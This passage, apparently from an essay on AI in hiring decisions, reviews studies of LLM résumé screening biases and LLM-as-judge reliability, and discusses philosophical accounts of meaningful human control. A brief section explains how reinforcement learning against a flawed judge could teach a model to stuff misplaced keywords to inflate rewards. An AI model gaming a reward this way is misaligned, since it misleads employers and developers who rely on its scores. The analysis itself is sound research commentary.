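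Interviews give a tool another reason to decline, because an applicant who says little about a skill may still have it. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, had a language model write 540 answers to interview questions. Some were meant to show competence, some to show bad practice, and some to say too little to tell, and each came in three different wordings. An automated evaluator could advance the applicant, reject them or defer. Its results on the final 216 answers depended on the method:

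| Method | Answers decided | Decisions that differed from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Score each criterion from 1 to 4 | 154 (71%) | 3 (1.9%) |
| Look for evidence for and against each criterion | 200 (93%) | 9 (4.5%) |
| The same, but check quotations and require one verdict across all three wordings | 184 (85%) | 7 (3.8%) |

The simplest method differed from the reference least often, but it also left the most answers undecided, and those may have been the hard ones. The safeguard of requiring the same verdict across wordings withheld 11 decisions in this test, 10 of which had matched the reference.

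However, the reference decisions came mostly from the same family of language models that had written the answers. The last column therefore shows how often two sets of machine judgements differed, which is weaker evidence than Castleman and colleagues' built-in differences. Alsayed also points out that wording is sometimes relevant. A muddled answer from an applicant for a customer support job is evidence of how they would talk to customers.

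### Order, format and irrelevant experience

Castleman and colleagues put the two résumés in random order. This stops a preference for the first or second position from distorting a model's average score, but an applicant in the less favoured position is still at a disadvantage. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) used the same construction for 14 jobs in India, with 15 versions of each base résumé, and measured the effect of order directly. It tested four models that anyone can download: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B.

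All four models chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra chose it less than half the time when it came first. In lists of four, the strongest applicant was most likely to be chosen when listed last. An employer can guard against this by running every comparison in both orders and treating the result as undecided if the verdict changes, though this doubles the number of comparisons.

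Results also depended on whether the researchers asked for a score or a yes-or-no decision. For a software engineering post, MiniMax-M3 gave the base résumé an average of 72 out of 100, which fell to 59.5 after the researchers removed three required qualifications. Yet when they asked only whether to shortlist the applicant, its answer was yes for every version every time. Scores from different models were not interchangeable. The cut-off score that best reproduced a model's own yes-or-no answers was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for two of the other models.

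Roy and colleagues also asked the models to report, for each qualification, whether the résumé contained evidence of it. This is close to the descriptive work that Robbins would leave to machines. When three required qualifications were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly reported that the evidence was missing 87% of the time, but MiniMax-M3 did so only 26% of the time. Descriptive outputs can be badly wrong, but a recruiter who doubts one can check it against the résumé.

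The right answers in this study were less certain than its method makes them seem. Fifteen professionals from the relevant fields reviewed the résumés, and their average agreement with the intended order was 81%. People who do the job may not always think that removing a qualification makes a résumé worse.

Much cruder tests can still find serious faults. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, asked the free versions of eight AI services to rate invented résumés out of 100. He first varied the applicants' names. The fast version of Grok, xAI's model, looked admirably fair on two of the three résumés, with the same average score for every group of names as for a résumé with no name. He then submitted the résumés for the wrong jobs. For a post as a human resources manager, two of the services gave these scores:

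| Applicant's experience | ChatGPT, fast version | Grok, fast version |
|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 83 | 92 |
| Managing a bank's call-centre team | 61 | 92 |
| Finance | 24 | 89 |

Grok treated the names alike partly because it treated nearly everyone alike. According to Sloane and colleagues, most audits cover only race and sex, and such an audit would have counted this result as a success.

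A further test suggests that Grok was responding to financial terms regardless of context. Webster wrote a résumé for somebody who had only worked in the service industry and submitted it for a finance director post. Grok gave it a score of 15. He then added financial terms in nonsensical contexts, such as overhearing conversations about working capital, and the score rose to 92. ChatGPT's fast version gave both résumés low scores, and its output described the second as reading like satire.

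Webster used only a few résumés, and the services have changed since 2025, so his scores are weak evidence of which product is best now. But they show that a model can pass a fairness audit without being able to do the job. Any employer could repeat the test in an afternoon.

### Rankings with the uncertainty shown

In their review of AI in recruitment, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) argue that evidence about one unit cannot support claims about a bigger one. A tool that scores well on fixed pairs may still do badly at finding the right people among everyone who applied, and a good ranking does not show that the facts behind it are true.

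In *Humble AI in the real-world*, Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025) examined rankings on a widely used hiring platform, using pools of 1,000 candidates from which a recruiter would look at 50. The platform's program gave each candidate one score. To measure how much each score could vary, the researchers repeatedly hid random parts of a candidate's profile and had the program score the rest, which produced a range of scores for each candidate. They then drew one score per candidate from these ranges, ranked everybody, and repeated the process to estimate each candidate's probability of holding each rank. A candidate who came first in half the draws and ninth in the other half would have an expected rank of fifth.

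Most of the candidates were indistinguishable because their possible ranks overlapped so much, which the printed list from 1 to 1,000 did not show. Nair and colleagues also compared the ordinary rankings with rankings by expected rank for 16 job listings. Based on the overlaps they report, the two shortlists of 50 would share 41 names for a warehouse job, about 13 for the median job, and none for a business development manager.

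This does not prove that the ordinary rankings were arbitrary. If applicant 4's forklift licence is hidden from the program, her score should fall. So only some of the spread is noise, and the rest is a proper response to qualifications. The researchers also tested their method on artificial data with a known true ranking. When they added noise to the scores, average ranks came closer to the true ranking than a single set of scores did. They acknowledge that they had no true ranking for the real candidates, but they found that this program, on these profiles, gave a recruiter little reason to prefer the candidate ranked 40th to the one ranked 60th.

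### Language models as judges of text

Developers comparing chatbots have the same problem as the recruiter, but with many thousands of answers to rate. They often give the work to an LLM judge. The practice spread quickly in 2023, when Zheng and colleagues reported that strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general conversation. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) still cites that result to justify using LLM judges.

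Agreement with people sets no minimum on accuracy, as the calculations with recruiters showed, and some of it happens by chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgements. They corrected for chance with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Norman and colleagues used several sets of test questions, including MT-Bench and JudgeBench. MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced, records which of two answers human experts preferred, whereas in JudgeBench one answer is objectively correct.

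| Judge | Agreement, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Agreement, JudgeBench | Kappa, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 0.51 | 96% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 0.49 | 96% | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 0.46 | 81% | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 0.47 | 66% | 0.28 |

The four judges look almost equally good when compared with human preferences, but they differ by as much as 30 percentage points on questions with a correct answer. Validating Llama 3.3 70B on MT-Bench alone would not show a developer how often it prefers a wrong answer.

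Norman and colleagues attribute the low kappas on MT-Bench to chance agreement, but chance cannot explain all of the difference between agreement and kappa. MT-Bench has three labels, for the first answer being better, the second being better, or a tie. If chance agreement is one third, as they suggest, an agreement of 85% gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33)/0.67, or about 0.78. More likely, their agreement figure leaves out every comparison the human experts called a tie, while the kappa appears to include them. A kappa of 0.51 would then correspond to agreement on only about 67% of all comparisons. If so, the judges' main weakness on MT-Bench is much like the one Castleman and colleagues found with résumés. The judges are fairly good at picking the answer people prefer, but poor at recognising when people have no preference.

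Presentation order also affects models that judge text. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge should favour each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 came within half a percentage point of that. Qwen 3 8B favoured one position 69% of the time, although its verdicts were almost identical when it saw the same pairs again in the same order. A developer who tested only that consistency would have rated it among the best judges.

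The median judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs when the order of the two answers changed. When a verdict changes on JudgeBench, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, so a judge that changes its verdict on 17% of pairs is wrong in at least 8.5% of its verdicts. On MT-Bench, a changed verdict may only mean that the two answers were equally good.

Studies from 2023 found that judges favoured long answers, but this bias seems to have faded. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, length had almost no correlation with the verdict. They used a single set of instructions and switched off the models' extended reasoning, so other set-ups could give different results. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), however, tested for twelve kinds of bias and found that most judges, including strong ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were severely affected by many of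 them.

Judges also tend to prefer text they wrote themselves. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, later research linked this preference to how familiar the text is to the judge, not only to which model family produced it. If familiarity is the cause, a judge from a different company may not solve the problem, since models trained on similar material may find the same phrases familiar. Castleman and colleagues found that Claude and Gemini did not consistently do better on résumés from their own model, but the same model had written both résumés in each pair, so familiarity with its writing could not favour one over the other.

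### When more than one rating is reasonable

Tests like MT-Bench compare a judge's ratings with a "gold label", usually the answer that most human raters gave. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that many items have no such label because more than one rating is reasonable, a condition called rating indeterminacy. For example, raters may reasonably disagree about whether a long answer is helpful, or whether a remark is toxic in a particular culture.

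The usual method forces each rater to pick one option, which hides cases where a rater finds more than one answer reasonable. Suppose ten recruiters must say whether applicant 4 is suitable. Three think she clearly is, three think she clearly isn't, and four think either answer is reasonable. Recruiters are cautious, so all four choose "unsuitable", which becomes the gold label by seven votes to three. If the recruiters could have ticked every answer they found reasonable, both answers would have received seven ticks, so the majority for "unsuitable" reflects only how cautious people behave when they have to choose.

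A judge that says "suitable" is marked wrong under the first method but scores as well as any other under the second. The first method can therefore rank a worse judge above a better one. If the better judge resolves unclear cases generously while the recruiters resolve them cautiously, it will look bad even if it has understood every application, and a worse judge that happens to share the recruiters' caution will look good.

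Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial language models as judges of toxic comments. The model that ranked best by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for comments with more than one reasonable rating. They recommend asking raters for every reasonable answer, or at least letting them answer "maybe". This takes more of the raters' time, but it distinguishes raters who disagree about a comment from those who think it could go either way, which a forced choice can't do.

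Guerdan and colleagues' method still requires someone to decide how many raters must find a remark toxic before a website hides it. They treat this threshold as a policy choice that no amount of rating can determine.

### Rewards with and without a checkable answer

A faulty judge does more damage when developers use it to train other models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those with high rewards. In mathematics, a short program can calculate the reward by comparing the model's final answer with the correct one. This comparison does not test whether the reasoning was sound, but well-written prose does not raise the reward.

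Nobody can write such a program for a letter of condolence. Developers instead collect human preferences between pairs of answers and train a second model to predict them, or they write a rubric (a list of criteria) and have a language model score each answer against it. Either way, the reward is itself an evaluative output.

Norman and colleagues' results indicate how much less reliable such rewards may be. The two best judges reached kappas of 0.84 and 0.88 on questions with a correct answer, but only about 0.5 on human preferences. A developer could often check answers to the first kind of question without a judge. When she has no other way to check, the judge agrees much less closely with the people it stands in for, although some of that disagreement may be reasonable. Norman and colleagues did not train any models with these judges, so the figures measure the quality of the signal and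 not its effect.

Training can also make a judge's occasional errors frequent. In Webster's test, a few misplaced financial terms raised an unqualified applicant's score from 15 to 92. Few honest applicants would write such a résumé. But if a developer used Grok's ratings to reward a model for writing résumés, adding the terms to a résumé like that one would earn a far higher reward. Training could therefore teach the model to add them whether or not the applicant knew anything about finance. Fluri and colleagues found many more inconsistencies in a chess engine when they searched for them than when they sampled at random. Reinforcement learning is a similar search, so it can find faults in a judge that no tester thought to look for.

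### Clear pairs and close pairs

Testers can only be sure of the right answer if one option is at least as good in every relevant respect. Few real choices are like that. Suppose an employer cares about *m* qualities, and that these are independent of one another and never tie. The chance that one of two random applicants is better in all of them is:

2 × (1/2)^*m*

If qualities were independent, the chance that one of two applicants is better in every way would be 50% for two qualities, about 6% for five and 0.2% for ten. Real qualities tend to go together, so such pairs are more common than this among all applicants. They are probably rarer among finalists, because the applicants who were worse in every way are already out.

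An employer can rule out an incompetent model with little effort by testing it on pairs where one applicant is clearly better, before it assesses real applications. But these pairs cannot show how a model handles close ones. To turn applicants 4 and 7 into a test case, the tester would have to decide how much speed matters, and the model's score would then measure whether the model agreed with her.

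## What accounts of meaningful human control require

An employer who buys a ranking tool without deciding how much speed matters leaves that choice to the vendor, or to whatever pattern the software found in past hiring decisions. Accounts of meaningful human control set conditions for keeping such choices with people. Most of these conditions don't require proof that a ranking is correct, so an employer who can't verify the tool's rankings might still be able to control the tool.

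### From weapons to software

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British non-profit that campaigns for limits on weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, date it to the group's 2013 report on autonomy in British weapon systems. By 2014 the concept had become a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention.

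Article 36 started from the premise that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. Its second premise was that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts them, without clear awareness of the situation, does not have enough control.

The premise about the button also applies to hiring. Suppose the warehouse manager clicks "accept" whenever the tool prints a list of applicants. She has formally made every decision, but she would have accepted almost any list. According to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, people in her position often have limited information and little time, and the way a system presents its output can bias them.

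In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) add that someone may influence one part of a process but not the part that matters most morally. For example, the manager can reorder the ten names but can't change what the tool counts as a strength. They also warn against making people responsible for a machine just because they were present. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Blaming a person who lacked these would be unfair, and a court might not convict.

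People in the weapons debate also disagree about when someone has to exercise control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report one proposal that careful planning under NATO's existing targeting procedures is enough, and another that an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it starts. Similarly, an employer could approve the tool's criteria once a year, or have a recruiter decide on every application, which would use up much of the time the tool was meant to save.

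### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based their account on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people control an action if it comes from a decision-making process that responds to reasons and is their own. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but through a process that somebody else put there.

They adapted this into two conditions for a system under meaningful human control:

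- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- Tracing: someone can trace what the system does back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, with a proper moral understanding of it.

Later versions of the tracing condition also require technical understanding. "System" here covers the hiring software, the manager, the firm's procedures and the law that applies to them.

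Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, use a thermometer to explain tracking. The mercury rises and falls with the temperature but not with the humidity, so it tracks only temperature. Similarly, a person who always takes the higher-paying job is tracking pay. Control in this sense does not require anyone to operate the machine. In *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, it is a matter of degree, and the better a system's behaviour follows its controllers' reasons, the more control they have.

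Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track these reasons "demonstrably and verifiably". Consistency checks can test whether the system responds to them, even if nobody knows the right ranking. For example, Applicant 4's score should fall if a tester deletes the forklift licence from her application, and stay the same if the tester changes only her name.

Such tests mostly show the direction of a response, not whether its size is right. A tool that gave the licence a tenth of the weight it deserves would still move applicant 4 down when the licence was removed. Someone must also decide which reasons are relevant before testing can begin. If the firm wants a supervisor who prevents accidents, but the tool was trained to predict who stays for a year, the tool may ignore a record of skipped safety checks. It would then fail the tracking condition even though it worked as the vendor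 intended.

Tracing fails in a different way, because the necessary understanding is split between two people and neither has enough of it to meet the condition. The vendor's engineer may know how the software works but nothing about warehouses, while the manager knows the job but thinks the scores are facts. The firm would have to train the manager until she knew, for instance, that the tool had been tested only on office staff, and give her the power to act on that knowledge. Naming one of them as "responsible" in a policy document would not help.

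Kuilman (2025), in *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, doubts that knowing who did what, and who knew what, is enough to identify the responsible person. A designer cannot foresee everything a system will do or how people will use it, and a system can invite users to act in some way without forcing them. The manager who follows a ranking is free to ignore it, but the vendor who puts a "1" next to a name presumably expects her to be guided by it. Kuilman concludes that tracing also needs norms about who ought to answer for what.

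### Four properties for designers

Tracking and tracing are hard to build into a product, since an engineer has no obvious way to write "respond to the relevant moral reasons" as a specification. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, who include engineers, philosophers and designers, tried to fill the gap with four properties. Applied to the warehouse tool, they come to something like this:

| Property | What it could mean for the warehouse tool |
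|---|---|
| The system has an explicit domain of morally significant situations in which it ought to operate | It ranks people for this post only, and never uses hints about pregnancy or health |
| People and AI have compatible representations of the task and of each other | The manager knows that a score of 80 is not an 80% chance of success |
| A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system | A clerk who cannot change the order does not answer for it |
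| Explicit links connect the AI's actions to people aware of their moral responsibility | Records show who chose the criteria and who approved the cut-off score |

The first property extends an idea from automated driving. Carmakers specify the roads, weather and traffic in which a car can drive itself, and outside those conditions the human driver is responsible. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add moral limits to the technical ones. For example, hiring software should not infer from an applicant's social media posts whether she plans to have children, even though it probably can.

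One of their two examples is a hiring scenario in which software scores recorded video interviews for traits such as creativity and conscientiousness, using facial expressions, tone of voice and choice of words. It learned to do this from current employees' interviews and annual evaluations. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software compiles the list of candidates who advance. Neither the employer nor the candidates learn how it calculated the scores.

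The employer in this scenario controls little besides the pass mark. She can lower it to let more people through, but she can't tell from the scores whether the software marks down candidates who don't smile. If it does, holding her responsible for the resulting rejections would conflict with the third property, unless she could have demanded a better system. In that case, she may be responsible for buying this one.

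A ranking tool could have all four properties and still put a mediocre applicant first. The properties help to establish who set the standard and who is responsible for the result, but not whether the standard was good.

### Robbins on the three words

Robbins thinks accounts like these cover only part of what people might want from control. In a later analysis, he goes through the phrase "meaningful human control" word by word without trying to settle on one definition.

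"Human" could refer to the designer, the operator, the government or the person the machine judges. Most of the debate concerns operators. But an applicant also loses some control when she faces a camera instead of an interviewer, because she no longer knows how to make a good impression. "Control" could apply to the training data, the inputs, the outputs or the situations in which people may use the system.

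"Meaningful" is the most ambiguous of the three. It may restrict which humans count, so that only somebody with medical training can control a program that reads X-rays. It may also describe the control itself. Robbins cites research that drivers need 8 to 15 seconds to regain awareness of the road after a car's automation prompts them to take over, which is much too long in an emergency. More time does not always help. When an algorithm flagged Eyal Weizman, a professor who investigates war crimes, as a security threat, he lost his permission to travel to the United States without a visa. The official handling his case did not know why the algorithm had flagged him, and asked for 15 years of his travel history to find out.

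Robbins also considers a reading on which "meaningful" describes what people should keep control over, namely the things that matter in life and the standards by which they call something good, bad or beautiful. This reading best explains his opposition to evaluative machines. He worries that software that decides who gets a job may gradually change people's idea of a good candidate. He also imagines schoolchildren forcing themselves to smile so that a machine will count them as "engaged".

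The warehouse could lose control in this way without anyone noticing. Suppose the tool favours people who write confidently about themselves. The firm hires them, they become the supervisors everyone knows, and their records go into the data for the next version of the tool. Applicants learn to write confidently. Ten years later, a new recruiter sincerely believes that a good supervisor is a confident one, though the firm never decided that it wanted confidence. This is a prediction about how such tools affect people's values, and Robbins's examples do not establish how often it happens. Human recruiters can also develop bad habits, but one recruiter's habits don't usually spread to many firms, as a tool's can when those firms buy the same software.

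In his thesis, Robbins argues that part of keeping control is restricting machines to outputs that do not amount to value judgements. He considers moral decisions the most important ones people make, so he thinks a society that gives these decisions to machines has lost control over them, however carefully someone supervises each machine. If he is right, the warehouse tool fails to meet the requirement for meaningful human control, regardless of the manager's training or how much time she has.

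### Envelopment

Robbins accepts that people can control a machine whose inner workings they don't understand, if they know and limit almost everything else about it. He calls this envelopment, a term from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. In robotics, an envelope is the space within a robot's reach. A dishwasher works well because engineers built a closed box suited to a simple machine. A humanoid robot at the sink would keep meeting new situations, and might scour a non-stick pan or wash a tablet computer along with the plates.

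Floridi uses the idea to explain why some robots succeed, while Robbins uses it to decide which machines are acceptable. He wants people to know five things about a machine before they use it:

- its training data
- its possible inputs
- its possible outputs
- its function
- the boundaries within which it will operate

Each kind of knowledge can prevent a particular mistake. Robbins mentions a skin-cancer program that did badly on dark skin. Researchers found that only ten of the 2,436 training images with a recorded skin colour showed darker skin. A doctor who knew that would trust the program less for patients with darker skin. Limits on outputs can make up for a lack of limits on inputs. Even if someone connected AlphaGo to security cameras all over the world, it could still only make legal moves in Go. A driverless car also faces endless new inputs, but its outputs can kill people.

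The warehouse could envelop most of its tool by feeding it only the application form, using it only for this post, and insisting that the vendor disclose the training data. The function is harder to envelop, because "find the best supervisor" is not precise until the employer says what "best" means. Robbins also admits that envelopment does not settle which functions are acceptable. A well-enveloped machine could have the function of killing someone. His ban on evaluative outputs is therefore an additional requirement.

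In 2021, Robbins could set aside general-purpose AI as a distant prospect. Recruiters now screen applications with general-purpose language models, and employers usually can't inspect the training data. An employer can still narrow how a model is used, for instance by giving it a fixed application form and accepting only "yes", "no" or "unclear" for each qualification. That would envelop the model's inputs, outputs and function, but not its training data.

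### When the reasons do not settle the answer

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that the reasons a system should track may not favour any one option, as in Chang's cases of parity. He uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist.

Kozlovski examines three proposals for making tracking work and finds that none deals with such cases. One would have systems track only good reasons and ignore whatever else motivates people, but good reasons don't settle the choice between law and the clarinet. Another, the moral domain of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, excludes some reasons, such as an applicant's family plans, but the reasons that remain may still not settle the matter.

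The third proposal, by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, orders reasons by how directly they influence the system's behaviour. In their example, a driver, Lucy, wants to steer her automated car herself. The car lets her, because no more general reason counts against it. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, her immediate wish conflicts with the standing aim of safety, so the car takes over again. A hiring tool could follow a similar rule by ignoring the manager's wish to fill the post tonight whenever that wish conflicted with safety at work.

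That rule works because safety clearly comes before Lucy's wish. To settle closer cases, the designers would have to give every reason a number. Kozlovski objects that this creates a common scale where there may not be one. He compares assigning these numbers to calculating the perfect response to a mutiny. A commander may have to weigh justice against reconciliation, and no amount of computing power would show that one of several defensible responses was best.

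Suppose that all the employer's reasons are compatible with giving speed either 50% or 60% of the weight when comparing the two warehouse applicants. One tool could recommend applicant 7 and another applicant 4, although both tools responded correctly to all of her reasons. Tracking would rule out a tool that preferred someone clearly worse than both applicants, but it could not explain why either tool recommended the applicant it did.

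Tracing is also weakened, because the manager may ask for an explanation, and if the reasons did not settle the choice, no honest list of them will explain it. Kozlovski imagines a meal planner that recommends a banana over a pear "because of its creaminess". The user learns something good about bananas, but not why creaminess should count for more than the pear's sweetness. The explanation "Applicant 4 is fast" has the same defect.

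Kozlovski leaves the solution to future research, but he describes some options. The system could decline to choose, as several language models often did when two résumés were equally good. He warns that this would make the system much less useful if such cases are common. He believes they are, though his support comes mostly from philosophical examples, and he calls for case studies. Designers could also pick one precise meaning of "best" from the acceptable ones. On Chang's view, a person can commit herself to one of the alternatives, which gives her a new reason to choose it. An employer could do this before any applications arrive, by deciding that her warehouse will put training first. A tool could then track her commitment, but if the firm just relied on the vendor's default setting, there would be no commitment by anyone at the firm to track.

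### Whether control rules out evaluative outputs

We can compare the accounts on two versions of the tool. One learned from the firm's past hiring decisions how to rank applicants. The other is the formula for speed and training, with weights the employer chose. Both print "ranked 1st" beside the top applicant's name.

| Requirement | Tool that learned from past decisions | Formula with the employer's weights |
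|---|---|---|
| Article 36: more than pressing a button | Fails if the manager accepts every list unread | Also fails if the manager accepts every list unread |
| Tracking | Passes only if someone states the relevant reasons and tests show that rankings follow them | Passes if speed and training really are the relevant reasons |
| Tracing | Passes only if somebody understands both the tool and the job | Passes if the employer understands her formula and accepts responsibility for it |
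| Four design properties | Hard to pass, because the manager cannot change the criteria | Easier to pass, because the employer can |
| Envelopment | Fails while "best" has no stated meaning | Passes for the stated function |
| Allowing for reasons that don't settle the order | Fails if it always prints one winner | Passes if the employer knowingly made the choice herself |
| No evaluative outputs | Fails | Fails, if taken literally |

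Control does not require a ban on evaluative outputs. The formula prints "ranked 1st", and the employer can still predict what it will do, explain any result, and change the weights tomorrow. It is hard to think of anything else she would need to control it.

Robbins makes much the same concession about loans. He allows that a machine could usefully apply clear rules that people have chosen, since it would never be tired or have a bad day. He thinks people lose control when a machine learns its own opaque rules from past loans. He therefore objects mainly to standards that machines produce and people cannot examine, and much less to the wording of a machine's output. A ban limited to such standards is far more plausible as a condition of control. It also comes close to the tracking condition, since people can hardly verify that a system follows their reasons without access to its standards.

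Disagreement remains about learned systems that people can test. Suppose a neural network sees only ten yes-or-no facts about each applicant, all of them clearly favourable, such as holding a forklift licence. A computer could list the scores of all 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible applicants and make the 5,120 comparisons needed to confirm that gaining a qualification never lowers a score. The employer could look up whether a licence outweighs experience of night shifts, and overrule the answer if she disagreed. The network would remain opaque, but she could still inspect its standard, because the complete list of scores is the standard. Envelopment makes this possible by keeping the number of inputs small.

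The method fails when the tool reads whole applications, because nobody can list every possible application. An employer might instead give a language model written instructions to prefer people who are "reliable" and "patient with new staff". She has chosen the words, but the model determines what counts as patience. If McDowell is right about thick terms, more detailed instructions will never fully specify this. She can compare her own judgements of a sample of applications with the model's, which would give her some control over how it applies her criteria on average, but less over any one applicant's result.

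New kinds of reasons will also come up, such as applicant 4's night deliveries for a food bank. Kuilman argues that designers cannot know every relevant consideration in advance, and recommends letting people contest a system throughout its life so that their objections can change it. Under this approach, applicant 4 could point out what the warehouse tool's ranking missed, and someone would have the authority to change both the criteria and her place on the list.

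These measures protect one employer's control over one tool, but they do less to address Robbins's worry that machines will change what people value. If several hundred firms buy the same software, each could examine the vendor's suggested weights, find them reasonable and keep them. Every firm might then meet the tracking and tracing conditions, yet they would all judge applicants throughout the region by the same idea of a good supervisor. Kuilman notes that technology becomes harder to change once institutions have developed around it, and suggests limiting how many people may use a system.

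## Arguments for leaving evaluative decisions to people

Limiting how many firms use one tool would not satisfy an applicant who thinks a person should have judged her. One argument for her view is Robbins's efficacy argument, that nobody can establish how well an evaluative machine works. Philosophers and legal scholars have offered others, about responsibility for a verdict, the choice of standards, and what evaluators owe the people they judge. None of these arguments depends on showing that the tool got a ranking wrong.

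### Responsibility for a verdict

Robbins claims in *What machines shouldn’t do* that machines lack the moral agency that evaluation requires. One way to set out the argument is:

1. Only a moral agent, someone whom others can hold responsible, can evaluate anything.
2. Nobody can hold a machine responsible for its outputs.
3. So machines cannot evaluate, and people should not delegate evaluation to them.

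Sparrow et al. defend the second premise by arguing that holding someone responsible makes sense only if we can imagine them feeling remorse or suffering punishment. They say we distinguish remorse from annoyance by a person's face and voice, and something that looks like a filing cabinet gives us no such evidence. They accept that this account is controversial, but the rest of their case depends only on its conclusion.

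The philosopher Michael Wilby rejects that conclusion. He thinks we should look at how people hold one another responsible in practice instead of searching for a metaphysical criterion, and that on this approach people can hold AI responsible in some circumstances. Holding AI responsible has to involve more than taking a faulty system out of service, since firms do that with forklifts without holding them responsible.

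Premise 1 is less secure. AlphaGo rates moves as good or bad without being a moral agent, so the premise is false if "evaluating" just means producing an evaluative output. Robbins needs a stronger sense of "evaluating", in which a person who evaluates something commits to defending the verdict.

Sparrow et al. describe such a sense, using the work of the philosopher Robert Brandom. For Brandom, a speaker who asserts something takes responsibility for it, undertaking to give reasons if challenged and to act as though the claim is true. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, and then makes no move to leave, has not really made the claim. A parrot trained to squawk "That is red" at red things has not made a claim either, although a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as they could from a light sensor.

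Sparrow et al. think the outputs of AI are like a parrot's squawks. When a hiring tool prints "strong candidate", nobody has testified that the applicant is one. The words become testimony only when a person vouches for them, and that person must answer for them if they are false. Relying on the machine might excuse her, but it would not justify the claim.

This argument applies to both descriptive and evaluative outputs, so it doesn't support Robbins's distinction between them. A machine's "holds a forklift licence" is as much a squawk as its "strong candidate". The argument also allows a person to vouch for a machine she doesn't understand. Sparrow et al. concede that it may be enough for someone whose peers respect her judgement to have watched the machine over time and found it reliable.

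A recruiter who vouches for a screening tool's output needs a way to check it. If the tool reports which applicants hold forklift licences, she could compare its output with the licences. If it makes an evaluative judgement, such as "strong candidate", she needs a standard that people accepted beforehand, or she has to judge the applicants herself. The argument therefore supports requiring somebody to vouch for evaluative outputs, and explains why doing so honestly can take a lot of work. It supports banning these outputs only where nobody is in a position to vouch for them.

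### Who decides what counts as good

Robbins also argues that machines should not be in a position to change people's values, as a hiring tool could if a firm came to admire the confident writers it kept selecting. His reasoning seems to be:

1. People's idea of a good candidate depends partly on whom they see succeed.
2. A machine that chooses who succeeds therefore influences that idea.
3. People, and not machines, should determine what counts as good.
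4. So machines should not choose.

The third premise goes back to at least 1979, when the philosopher James Moor concluded that computers should never choose human values and goals. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, objects that this rule is impossible to follow, because values are intertwined with the way computers make decisions. In the warehouse formula, for example, a programmer who leaves out training has given it a weight of zero, and one who includes it has to choose some other weight, so every version of the program reflects a value judgement.

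If Johnson is right, a ban on any machine influence over values would rule out the employer's own formula, and possibly her spreadsheet. Other people and institutions also change people's values. Teachers at a school that ranks pupils by exam marks may come to think of a good pupil as one who passes exams, even if they mark every paper by hand.

A defender of the argument can reply that people should be able to notice such changes and reverse them. A firm could write down what it wants from a supervisor before it buys the tool, then compare that description each year with the people it has promoted. If confidence has become important and nobody can say why, the firm can change the criteria. This reply replaces the ban in step 4 with a requirement that people choose the criteria and keep reviewing them.

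### Power to override without judgement

Giving a recruiter the power to overrule the tool does not ensure that anybody reviews its criteria. Walton (2026), in *The Decision No One Authored*, describes a recruiter who receives a ranked shortlist from software that predicts "high performers" from the firm's past hiring. She can override it at any time, and the firm can name her as the person who signed off each decision. Yet she has never asked whether the firm's old records contain a sensible definition of merit. Walton is an independent researcher whose company builds AI systems for small businesses, and his paper is a preprint that has not yet been through peer review. His argument is roughly this:

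1. It is fair to hold someone answerable for an evaluative decision only if she exercised judgement about the standard behind it.
2. A recruiter can have full power to override a ranking without ever exercising that judgement.
3. So the power to override does not make her answerable, and blaming her may be scapegoating.

The tracing condition requires a person who understands the system and her responsibility for it. Walton adds that she must have used that understanding. He identifies five points at which somebody has to judge: what the system is for, what standards its outputs must meet, whether the outputs meet those standards, whether to act on the outputs, and what final form the decision takes. The recruiter in his example takes part only in the last two.

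Walton argues that more reliable software makes this worse because it gives people good reason to stop checking. He compares the effect to the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which a component kept operating outside its tested limits and people took each safe return as evidence that exceeding the limits was safe.

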